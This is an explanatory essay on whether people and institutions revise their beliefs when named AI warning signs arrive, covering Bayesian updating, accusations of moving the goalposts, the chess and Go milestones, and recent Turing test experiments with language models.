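# Do People and Institutions Change Their Minds When Their Stated AI Warning Signs Arrive?

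## What counts as keeping to a stated warning sign

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a warning sign is an observable event that someone names in advance as a reason to change a belief or take an action. Since the early days of computing, people have named events such as a machine winning at chess or Go, passing as human in conversation, solving a language test, helping a novice with virology, or automating AI research. Many of these events have now happened. The promised response is the change of belief or the action that was supposed to follow, and a conditional claim is a statement that links the sign to the response, such as "I'll worry once machines can do X". Some AI companies now build their safety policies from conditional claims, so the record of earlier ones is of practical use. That record needs careful reading because it is often unclear what a speaker promised, and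 breaking the promise is sometimes reasonable.

### The parts of a conditional claim

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines a sceptic who says "until I see the experts worrying, I'm at less than 1%", where the 1% is the probability that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe. The warning sign is that experts worry, and the promised response is a probability of 1% or more. A complete claim would also have a deadline and someone to judge whether the sign has arrived. This one has neither, and it doesn't specify which experts count or how many must worry, so the sceptic can keep dismissing the worried experts as the wrong ones.

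Contracts tend to be more explicit. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised an agreement that gives Microsoft special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The revision required a panel of experts to verify any such declaration and let Microsoft keep rights to later models through 2032. But Deni Ellis Béchard pointed out in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) that it was still hard to see how the panel would decide.

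Most claims about AI are less precise than a contract, so someone has to work out what would count as their coming true. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, accept "if A, then B will happen" as a prediction because believing it narrows the range of futures one expects. For vague claims, they advise extracting the part that observation could check. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for example, argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a formal system can express but not prove. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with a weaker, testable claim that self-reference will cause trouble in advanced AI and programmers will have to deal with it. They warn against using this method to weaken arguments one dislikes or strengthen those one favours. Whether an old remark fails can depend on whether a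 critic has broadened it or an admirer has narrowed it.

Conditional claims also differ in what they commit the speaker to. A criterion ("X would show real intelligence") commits the speaker only to a description of the machine. An alarm ("I'll worry when X") commits the speaker to a change of belief, which outsiders can see only through what the person later says and does. An if-then commitment ("if X, we will do Y") commits an institution to an action, such as adding safeguards or pausing, which leaves better evidence. It is easy to hold people to a commitment they did not make. For example, someone who thought that good chess required real intelligence had not promised to be frightened when IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

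### What the arrival of a sign does to a belief

An update is a change in how probable someone thinks something is, in response to new evidence. Downey's *Absence of Evidence* gives the usual definition of evidence: an observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when the alternative is.

Suppose a person gives 10% to some worrying hypothesis about AI and names a sign that might appear by a certain date. She thinks the sign has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Out of 1,000 such situations, the hypothesis is true in 100, and the sign appears in 80 of those. It is false in the other 900, and the sign appears in 90 of those. So the sign appears 170 times in all, and in 80 of these cases the hypothesis is true:

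(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

The sign does not appear in the other 830 situations, and the hypothesis is true in 20 of them, about 2.4%. She therefore has a 17% chance of a large move up and an 83% chance of a smaller move down. Weighted by those chances, her two possible new beliefs average to the 10% she started with. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) named the general rule that if a sign's arrival would raise a belief, its absence has to lower it. His example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that the courts treated both an evil life and a good life as proof of witchcraft.

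Suppose the sign arrives and she says that, on reflection, it was equally likely either way. Her arithmetic is then correct if she stays at 10%. But the same judgement applies to the time before the sign arrived, so its absence gave her no reason to lower her estimate to 2.4%.

She might instead take a middle position and decide that the sign was a poorer test than she had thought, with a 0.4 rather than 0.1 probability of appearing if the hypothesis is false.

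| Probability of the sign if the hypothesis is true | Probability of the sign if it is false | Belief if the sign arrives | Belief if it stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 18% | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% | 10% |

On this view she keeps most of her earlier reassurance, but she still has to raise her estimate from 10% to 18%. Learning that a sign means less than she thought usually justifies a smaller response, and justifies no response only in the extreme case. The table also depends on the deadline, because a sign that has not come yet is reassuring only to the extent that the worrying hypothesis made it likely by now.

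A stated warning sign should also affect someone's estimate before it appears. Carlsmith gives the example of a sceptic who puts the probability of AI catastrophe below 0.1% until the argument for it gets conventional academic recognition, such as a paper in *Nature*. If the sceptic thinks such a paper is 10% likely and would then go above 1%, that possibility alone should already put their estimate above 0.1%. More generally, Carlsmith notes, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that the probability they give a claim will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

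People can go wrong here without noticing, because a distant event frightens them less than a present one. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If their probability of catastrophe would be 50% in that case and 10% otherwise, it should be 42% today. But while GPT-6 is still hypothetical, they might guess 20% for the frightening case, arrive at 18% overall, and then jump to 50% when they meet the system. Carlsmith thinks he made this kind of mistake himself. He had published a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, which implied only about 8% once such systems existed. He realised that he expected to be more scared than that, and concluded that the 5% was too low. He would also rather people said "oops" than kept an old number to be consistent. That seems right, so a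 person can honestly depart from a stated warning sign if they say that the original claim was a mistake and explain why.

### Moving the goalposts and revising a standard

The suspicion that people do not keep honestly to their stated signs is about as old as the field of AI. In a pattern called the AI effect, people stop counting an ability as a mark of intelligence or humanity once machines have it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) finds this idea in "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", a section of a 1948 report by the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing wrote that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing, and that we are little tempted to see it once we can explain and predict the thing's behaviour. Gonçalves reads this as one reason Turing wanted ordinary people rather than experts to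 judge his later test of machine conversation.

The best-known version is Tesler's Theorem, from about 1970, which people usually quote as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". The computer scientist Larry Tesler writes in *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and so must find another name for whatever a machine or an animal turns out to be able to do. The misquotation turns this into a joke about a research field. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the history *Machines Who Think*, also thought the central issue was the social definition of "thinking", not the scientific one. These are observations by people close to the field, and psychologists looked for the effect in experiments only later.

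Even if the pattern is common, some of the reclassifying may be correct. Steve Newman defends it in *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023). Before chess programs existed, the only known chess players were people, who can also do many other things, so it was natural to assume that a machine would need general reasoning to play well. Then programs played well by searching through moves and scoring positions. Newman writes that "only by reaching the goal can we understand that the goal was incomplete." This is plausible for chess, and Carlsmith also says that machine chess proved weaker evidence than people had expected. But Newman was using the argument to support an estimate that AGI was decades away, and a person could repeat it after every new achievement without ever having to change their mind.

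A change of standard should count as moving the goalposts only if it replaces a stated standard after that standard has been met, for a reason not given or available beforehand. One check is whether the objection was already on record, as it was for chess. Gonçalves reports that Turing was happy with chess as a first testbed for machine intelligence until the second half of 1949, when critics including Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi pressed him. They dismissed chess as rule-bound and demanded mastery of language instead, and Turing built his test around conversation. This was almost half a century before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and no machine had yet met the old standard. Anyone who shared the 1949 objection could dismiss the 1997 result without moving the goalposts. The objection is a weaker defense for someone who had treated chess as the highest form of thought until Kasparov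 lost. It supports their new opinion of chess, but they could have used it when they set the standard.

The other check is whether the revision leads to new predictions that could fail. A philosopher who blogs as gus1365199 takes this check, in *Summits and Goalposts* (2026), from Imre Lakatos, who distinguished progressive research programmes from degenerating ones. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Newtonian astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Ptolemaic astronomers had kept adding epicycles to their model, which fitted the known motions of the planets but predicted nothing new. The blogger's example of a progressive revision in AI is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that grew out of François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. As AI systems caught up with one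 version, Chollet and colleagues released another that specified which abilities they thought were still missing.

This is a good test of whether the new standard is worth having, but it does not settle what the speaker should now believe. A researcher could produce excellent new tests for decades while AI systems passed every one, and at some point the passes together should count as evidence, even if no single pass was decisive. In the earlier table, a good reason to think less of the old sign lowers the person's estimate from 47% to 18%, but they still have to say that it has gone up from 10%.

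### Four questions, and a biased record

These distinctions suggest four questions for any particular case:

1. Did the event occur as worded?
2. Did the promised response follow?
3. If it did not, what reason did the speaker give?
4. Was that reason available before the event?

It can be hard to judge even whether a warning sign has arrived. *Toward Better AI Milestones* (Newman, 2023) gives the example of the first published work of fiction by a computer. That sign arrived in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of odd fragments by a simple program called Racter. The book interested readers only because a computer had written it. A sign can also be worded so that it never arrives, even as AI improves. Newman considered measuring progress by the share of open requests on public software projects that AI could resolve, but saw that AI would clear away every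 request it could handle. The share among the remaining requests would therefore always be near zero, however capable the systems became.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) catalogues the reasons experts give when events prove their forecasts wrong: the timing was off, it was a close call, they had bad luck. Any of these may be true. A claim that the timing was off is much easier to assess if the original forecast included a date.

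Another difficulty is that the known cases may not be representative. The magazine American Heritage recounts two famous forecasts from the 1960s. Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation, and Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. The magazine also reports that by 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on, but people quote this change of mind far less often. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that optimists are more likely to work in the field and that forecasts with shorter timelines are more likely to be published.

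A systematic collection of predictions can partly correct for selective quotation. People can find quotations to support the popular claims that forecasters always place the arrival of AI just before their own deaths and that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested both claims using a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a usable date for human-level AI. They found support for the second claim and none for the first.

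Good updating is especially likely to be missed because it is often gradual. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while less skilled ones tended to restate their first judgement or make rare, large revisions. The questions were not about AI, but the finding suggests why silence after a warning sign is hard to interpret. Someone who had been updating a few points at a time might have little left to change when the sign arrived, and would look from outside like someone who had ignored it.

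Some people do change their minds publicly. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), recalls thinking that acquaintances who staked their careers on AI were making a bad bet, and asks what he should learn from "bungling this". But few people write such essays, and nobody knows how many changed their minds without writing one. When language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence urged experts to register their forecasts for the next two years immediately. Such a register also preserves forecasts that nobody would later have thought worth quoting.

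## Chess and Go

Chess was an early standard for machine intelligence, and Go often replaced it after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. The accusation of moving the goalposts is mostly wrong for chess, because the result refuted a theory about what the game requires. The accusation is stronger for Go, because its most quotable warning sign appeared two months after the chess result had shown what could go wrong with such signs.

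### What chess was supposed to prove

In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, published a paper on their chess program. In its best-known sentence, they wrote that anyone who could devise a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted in Ensmenger's *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?*, 2011). This criterion was hedged and didn't commit them to alarm or action if it was met. Simon had made a bolder forecast in 1957, when he said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it.

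The criterion depended on a theory of how people play. The three researchers estimated that a human player considers well under 100 positions before moving, and concluded that skill lies in heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out the few moves worth examining. They expected similar rules to explain other kinds of thinking. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, cites a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that describes this faith and the obvious objection to it. The objection, which anyone could have raised in 1958, is that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

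The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) attacked the theory in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation. He wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" and reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the Newell, Shaw and Simon program in 35 moves. He also examined a transcript of a player thinking aloud. The player first notices that a rook is undefended, then works through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called these steps "zeroing in" and "counting out", and argued that computers could do only the second.

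His view of the future was less clear. He granted that chess is a finite, formal game, so a machine could in principle calculate everything. But he also wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. He put chess and Go in a class of activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent.

Douglas Hofstadter tied chess more closely to intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes Hofstadter's answer, which Hofstadter labelled a speculation. Programs might one day beat everyone, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might say they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. A single program that could beat everyone at chess but do nothing else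 would refute this.

### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue was such a program. It searched through possible moves and evaluated the positions they led to. A program of this kind lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. When it reaches its search limit, it scores the resulting positions with a formula that counts material (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) and adjusts for factors such as king safety. The program then works backwards, assuming that it will always choose the best branch for itself and that the opponent will always choose the branch that is worst for the program.

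Searching ahead in chess is difficult because the number of possible positions multiplies with each move. George Johnson gave the figures in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). With about 35 legal moves per turn, looking four moves ahead produces 35 × 35 × 35 × 35, or about 1.5 million, positions, and looking 14 ahead produces more than a billion trillion. But once a program finds one reply that ruins a move, it can skip the other replies. This pruning cut the 14-move search to perhaps 50 or 60 billion positions, which Deep Blue, at 200 million a second, could search in four or five minutes.

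A chess computer that calculates far enough ahead can appear to use judgement. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, described the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue. The machine gave up a pawn with no obvious way to win it back, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He later learned that it had calculated far enough ahead to find the moves that would recover the pawn. Kasparov lost that game but won the match 4 to 2.

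In May 1997 Kasparov narrowly lost the rematch, 3.5 to 2.5. Chabris's *Brave New Chess World* records this as the first match defeat of his career. His adviser Frederic Friedel said on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that Kasparov had resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and that 20 grandmasters in the auditorium had also missed the draw. Kasparov lost the last game after an early blunder. The title was not at stake, so a strict reader in 1997 could deny that a machine was "champion" or could "beat anyone". That objection lasted only until 2006, when Deep Fritz, a program running on an ordinary personal computer, beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4 to 2.

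Deep Blue was clearly not a general intelligence. Davis pointed out after the 1996 match that it could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

### A refuted theory and what it should have cost

Hofstadter had dropped his theory by then. In a February 1996 New York Times story, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He explained that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as one can fly without flapping wings, and said the computer gains of the previous decade had persuaded him. Kasparov had just won his match and would not lose to Deep Blue for another 15 months, so Hofstadter gave up the standard before any machine had met it.

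He also had little choice. If only a general intelligence can beat everyone at chess, then a program that does so with no understanding of checkmate must be generally intelligent. That conclusion was absurd, so the theory was wrong, and people who had held it did not have to conclude that Deep Blue was generally intelligent.

They did need to trust their own judgement less. Hofstadter had misjudged which abilities require general intelligence, and in the same interview he made a similar judgement, that music and literature, unlike chess, required a soul. If a computer created either at an artistic level, he said, "I would feel this is a terrible thing." This is much closer to an alarm than anything he had said about chess.

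Hofstadter largely kept to it. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program EMI for genuine Bach, and Hofstadter told The New York Times that the program made one wonder how deep great works of art really are. Language models did not change his view at first, and in 2022 he still described GPT-3 as clueless. By 2023 he had changed his mind. He said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected AI to eclipse humans soon. It is debatable whether the models' poetry was art, but he didn't use that doubt to avoid changing his mind.

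His 2023 account also listed Kasparov's defeat among the events that had given him pause. In 1996 he had said that Deep Blue's win in a single game "doesn't have to do with computers becoming intelligent". He may have misremembered his earlier view, but a result that meant little alone can also reasonably mean more as part of a series.

Simon kept the criterion instead. In the same 1996 story, he admitted that his ten-year forecast had failed and that he had not foreseen how much of the work brute force would do. He still said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", because the program also discarded useless moves. That is consistent with his early optimism, but Deep Blue gave little of the insight into human thought promised in the 1958 sentence. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, blamed the focus on tournaments. In a paper that SWI-Prolog hosts, he took up the comparison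 of chess to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly used in genetics laboratories, and wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for racing.

### Dreyfus and the charge of moving the goalposts

The day after Kasparov's defeat, Dreyfus told the NewsHour that the result had no bearing on everyday intelligence, because chess is an isolated domain in which a computer can run through the possibilities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused him of moving the goalposts, saying that Dreyfus had been sure thirty years earlier that no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus replied that he had only reported the state of the art in 1965 and had always accepted that computers could play championship chess in principle.

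Dreyfus's 1965 report supports him on the principle, but in it he also argued that heuristic programs would meet a limit in practice, and his reply left this out. His critics had been overstating his claim for decades. After the program Mac Hack beat him in 1967, Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, headed one section "Computers Can't Play Chess" and a subsection "Nor Can Dreyfus". Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge only the original text, not Dreyfus's later explanations. They find it remarkably prescient about the difficulties of 1960s AI, but wrong that computers were near the limit of what they could do. That seems fair. His point that chess is unlike ordinary life was on record long before 1997, so Dennett's charge fails, but Dreyfus should also have said that his practical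 forecast was wrong.

Dennett then asked Dreyfus to name in advance some tasks that Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, would never manage. Dreyfus answered that Cog would never understand natural language if its builders programmed it with symbolic rules. He added that he saw no reason why a computer simulating the brain's neurons could not be intelligent. Few claims in this history are as specific as his. The systems that later became fluent in language were neural networks, which are loosely modelled on neurons, so they fall under his exception.

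After the match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott admitted that he had been wrong. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalled telling his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He considered Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent because it was so narrow, but he rejected the popular argument that it could not be intelligent because it searched blindly. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that brains presumably work that way too.

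This distinction helps in judging other excuses, because a broader machine could meet the complaint about narrowness, but no machine could ever meet the complaint about blind mechanism. A person who relies on the second complaint therefore has no warning sign left. Even IBM seems to have been somewhat drawn to it. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (Taylor and Bringsjord, 1997) includes a mailing-list post from the day after the match that quotes the company's own list of questions and answers, which denied that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. The AI researcher who posted it objected ("don't take it away from us!") that few problems had been more closely identified with AI since the 1950s.

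### Go as the next standard

In February 1996 the technology forecaster Paul Saffo was already asking what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or filling in a tax form without triggering an audit. Johnson gave Go much more weight in his July 1997 article, writing that a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told him that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and that it might take even longer.

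There were good reasons to think Go was harder. Players take turns placing identical stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory, with about 200 possible moves on a typical turn. Four moves ahead there are 1.6 billion positions, about a thousand times as many as in chess. Johnson calculated that a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half per move to look 14 moves ahead, even with pruning. Even then, it could not reliably score the positions it found, because one stone can turn a large territory into a loss. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, said brute force was useless and that a program would have to "play smart like a person".

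But the article appeared two months after Deep Blue's win, so its readers had just seen a narrow program master a game that supposedly needed human thought. On that basis, ChessBase's *Forget chess* predicted that number-crunching would probably conquer Go before anyone had simulated human intuition. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted that a machine would reach championship level at Go within ten years, which was about right, but he wrongly expected it to use methods similar to Deep Blue's.

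Most estimates were longer. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida, but only with a four-stone head start, according to MetaFilter's *the machinery that was built up for computer chess is pretty useless*. A magazine article excerpted in Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* (2014) called expert-level play one of AI's "greatest unsolved riddles". Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, guessed that a program might need another ten years to beat a top player without a handicap. In January 2016 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5 to 0. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, still expected to beat it 5 to 0 or 4 to 1.

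### How AlphaGo won

AlphaGo beat Lee 4 to 1 in Seoul in March 2016. It used two kinds of neural network, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical connections. The policy network assigned a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions, and then improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, which it learned from games the program had played against itself. Earlier programmers had tried to write a formula for this by hand and failed.

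A tree search combined the two. At each point in the tree, AlphaGo explored the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of that move so far in the search, P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Take c = 1 for simplicity. A move with P = 0.4 that the search has tried nine times gets a bonus of 0.04, while an untried move with P = 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.1. The search will therefore try the neglected move unless the favourite's average result is better by more than 0.06. On reaching a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. After many rounds it played the move it had explored most.

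In its match with Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Fotland had been right that brute force would not be enough. The experts of 1997 had been right that a strong program would need to recognise patterns, but wrong to think this ability would bring the rest of human intelligence with it. In his 1965 table, Dreyfus had described play in chess and Go as "global intuition and detailed counting out", which is a fair description of AlphaGo's combination of a policy network and a search, although AlphaGo ran on digital computers.

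### Who deserved the credit?

Johnson returned to the subject in April 2016 in a New York Times article, "To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army". Hut admitted to him that his own estimate had been far off. But Johnson no longer thought the victory meant what he had said it would, and he stressed the human work behind it. Searle had made this argument more bluntly in 1996, when he called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk that somebody's designed". Oren Etzioni later dismissed game-playing as a warning sign on similar grounds.

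This was moving the goalposts, because Johnson could have given the same reason in 1997. It was already clear then that engineers would build any winning Go program, and his article described them at work. He could have defended a smaller revision by saying that Go, like chess, had turned out to need less general intelligence than people thought, but he would have had to admit that the same kind of theory had failed twice.

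The argument about credit can also be tested, because DeepMind later removed much of the human contribution. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from the rules and self-play, without human games, and after three days of training it beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

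The engineers supplied the learning method, the form of the network, the search, the rules and thousands of specialised chips, and they trained a separate network for each game, but they did not supply the knowledge of Go or chess that won these games. A critic can still give them credit for all they did supply, but the same argument applies to anything people build, including a machine that could do every human job, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to worry.

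Go provides better evidence against "as good as the real thing". In 2022 researchers trained an adversarial program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on AlphaZero's approach. The adversary's games showed that KataGo often failed to detect threats to large circular groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Davis had argued in 1996 that Kasparov beat Deep Blue by stepping back from the game to find where the machine was weak. He said this ability would still matter after machines won at chess, and two decades later it still mattered in Go.

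### Who responded

The 1958 sentence, Hofstadter's speculation and Johnson's article all described what a victory would show about machines, but nobody in either case had promised to do anything if one happened. The largest responses came from people and governments who had named no warning sign. Two days after Lee's match against AlphaGo ended, the South Korean government announced about one trillion won, then roughly $860 million, for AI research over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Lee retired in 2019, citing an opponent that nobody could defeat.

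China's response is harder to trace. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3 to 0, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the Ke Jie match China's "Sputnik moment". But the State Council had already made AI one of the priorities of its Internet Plus programme in July 2015, before AlphaGo had played Fan Hui. The matches probably made the plan more urgent and easier to win support for, but there is much less reason to think that China made a plan only because of them.

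After the Lee match, Stuart Russell said that AI methods were progressing much faster than expected, which made the question of their long-term outcome more urgent. Computers had beaten top players at chess 30 years after Simon's deadline, but they did so at Go some 80 years before Hut's date and several years before Coulom's. This timing was a reason to shorten other AI forecasts, even for someone who had decided that Go was a poor test of intelligence.

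## The Turing test

Alan Turing's test was harder to dismiss as narrow than chess or Go, because the interrogator can ask about anything. Language models have now passed its best-known version. A common response is that the test never measured intelligence. Some critics had argued this for decades, but others began to say it only when machines got close to passing.

### What Turing proposed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with one based on a party game. A man and a woman answer an interrogator's typed questions from another room. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" when a machine takes the man's place.

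This standard compares the machine with a human player. Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, or around 2000, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The machine would therefore fool at least 30% of interrogators. This famous figure is a forecast, and Turing didn't call it a pass mark.

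Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century, one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Turing thought we could learn more from a machine's success at the game than from its failure. A machine might play badly because it thought so differently from us, an objection he called "a very strong one". But he said the objection need not trouble us if a machine could play well. He was proposing a criterion for applying the word "think" to machines, and he did not say that meeting it should cause alarm or lead to any action.

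### What counts as a pass

Turing left much of the procedure open, including the number of parties, and these choices can decide the result. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran such a test online for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). With the best prompt, players judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In a controlled version with five-minute conversations, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. Jones and Bergen called this a pass because interrogators did no better than chance at spotting GPT-4, although it was still judged human less often than real people were, which is the comparison Turing used.

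In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person. This is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare the two directly. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators correctly identified older language models as the machine more than 90% of the time. A pass also means more, because a machine that interrogators judge to be the person half the time does as well as the people it is compared with.

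The length of the test and the judge's expertise also matter. An interrogator with hours can return to earlier answers, and one who knows how chatbots fail can target their weaknesses. A claim that a system "passed the Turing test" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the number of parties, the duration and the kind of judge.

### ELIZA, the Loebner contests and Goostman

The first programs to do well were simple. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from the 1960s, matched keywords in what people typed and turned them into replies. Gonçalves recounts that Weizenbaum called his experiment a "striking form of Turing's test". In the early 1990s Hugh Loebner began sponsoring regular contests for conversational programs. A program called PC Therapist won the first three, although nobody seriously thought any program of the time could pass the Turing test.

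In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that the program Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Knibbs reported in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet* that it had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations, above the organisers' threshold of 30%. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused gaps in its knowledge. When it had no good answer, it changed the subject, asked a question or made a joke.

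The organisers had turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark. Goostman reached the forecast figure, 14 years late, but did not match a human player. The figure was also a poor warning sign, because a program with little ability beyond evasion could reach it.

### The three-party experiments

The best evidence that a machine has passed the test comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

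Some models received only basic instructions and background information. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. ELIZA served as a check that interrogators were paying attention.

| Machine witness | Chosen as the human | Reached Turing's 30% | Reached 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | yes | yes |
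| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | yes | yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | yes | no |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | yes | no |
| ELIZA | 23% | no | no |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | no | no |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. They could do this because they compared each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. The human witnesses had no instructions to play a likeable character. Even some of ELIZA's wins came from interrogators who thought it too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

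The persona prompt is the main weakness of the result. Without it, both leading models fell below 50%, so people supplied some of the knowledge of how to seem human. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Their reply is a good reason to call the result a pass, but it doesn't show that the models could have worked out the strategy themselves.

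Because five minutes might also be too short, Jones and Bergen ran 396 further 15-minute games, with nearly three times as many messages. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. They left tests of an hour or more, and tests judged by experts in AI or psychology, to future work.

In a Finnish experiment from May 2026, described in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen instead gave GPT-5.2 the same description of the game that people received and had it write its own role prompt. They had predicted that it would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human did especially badly.

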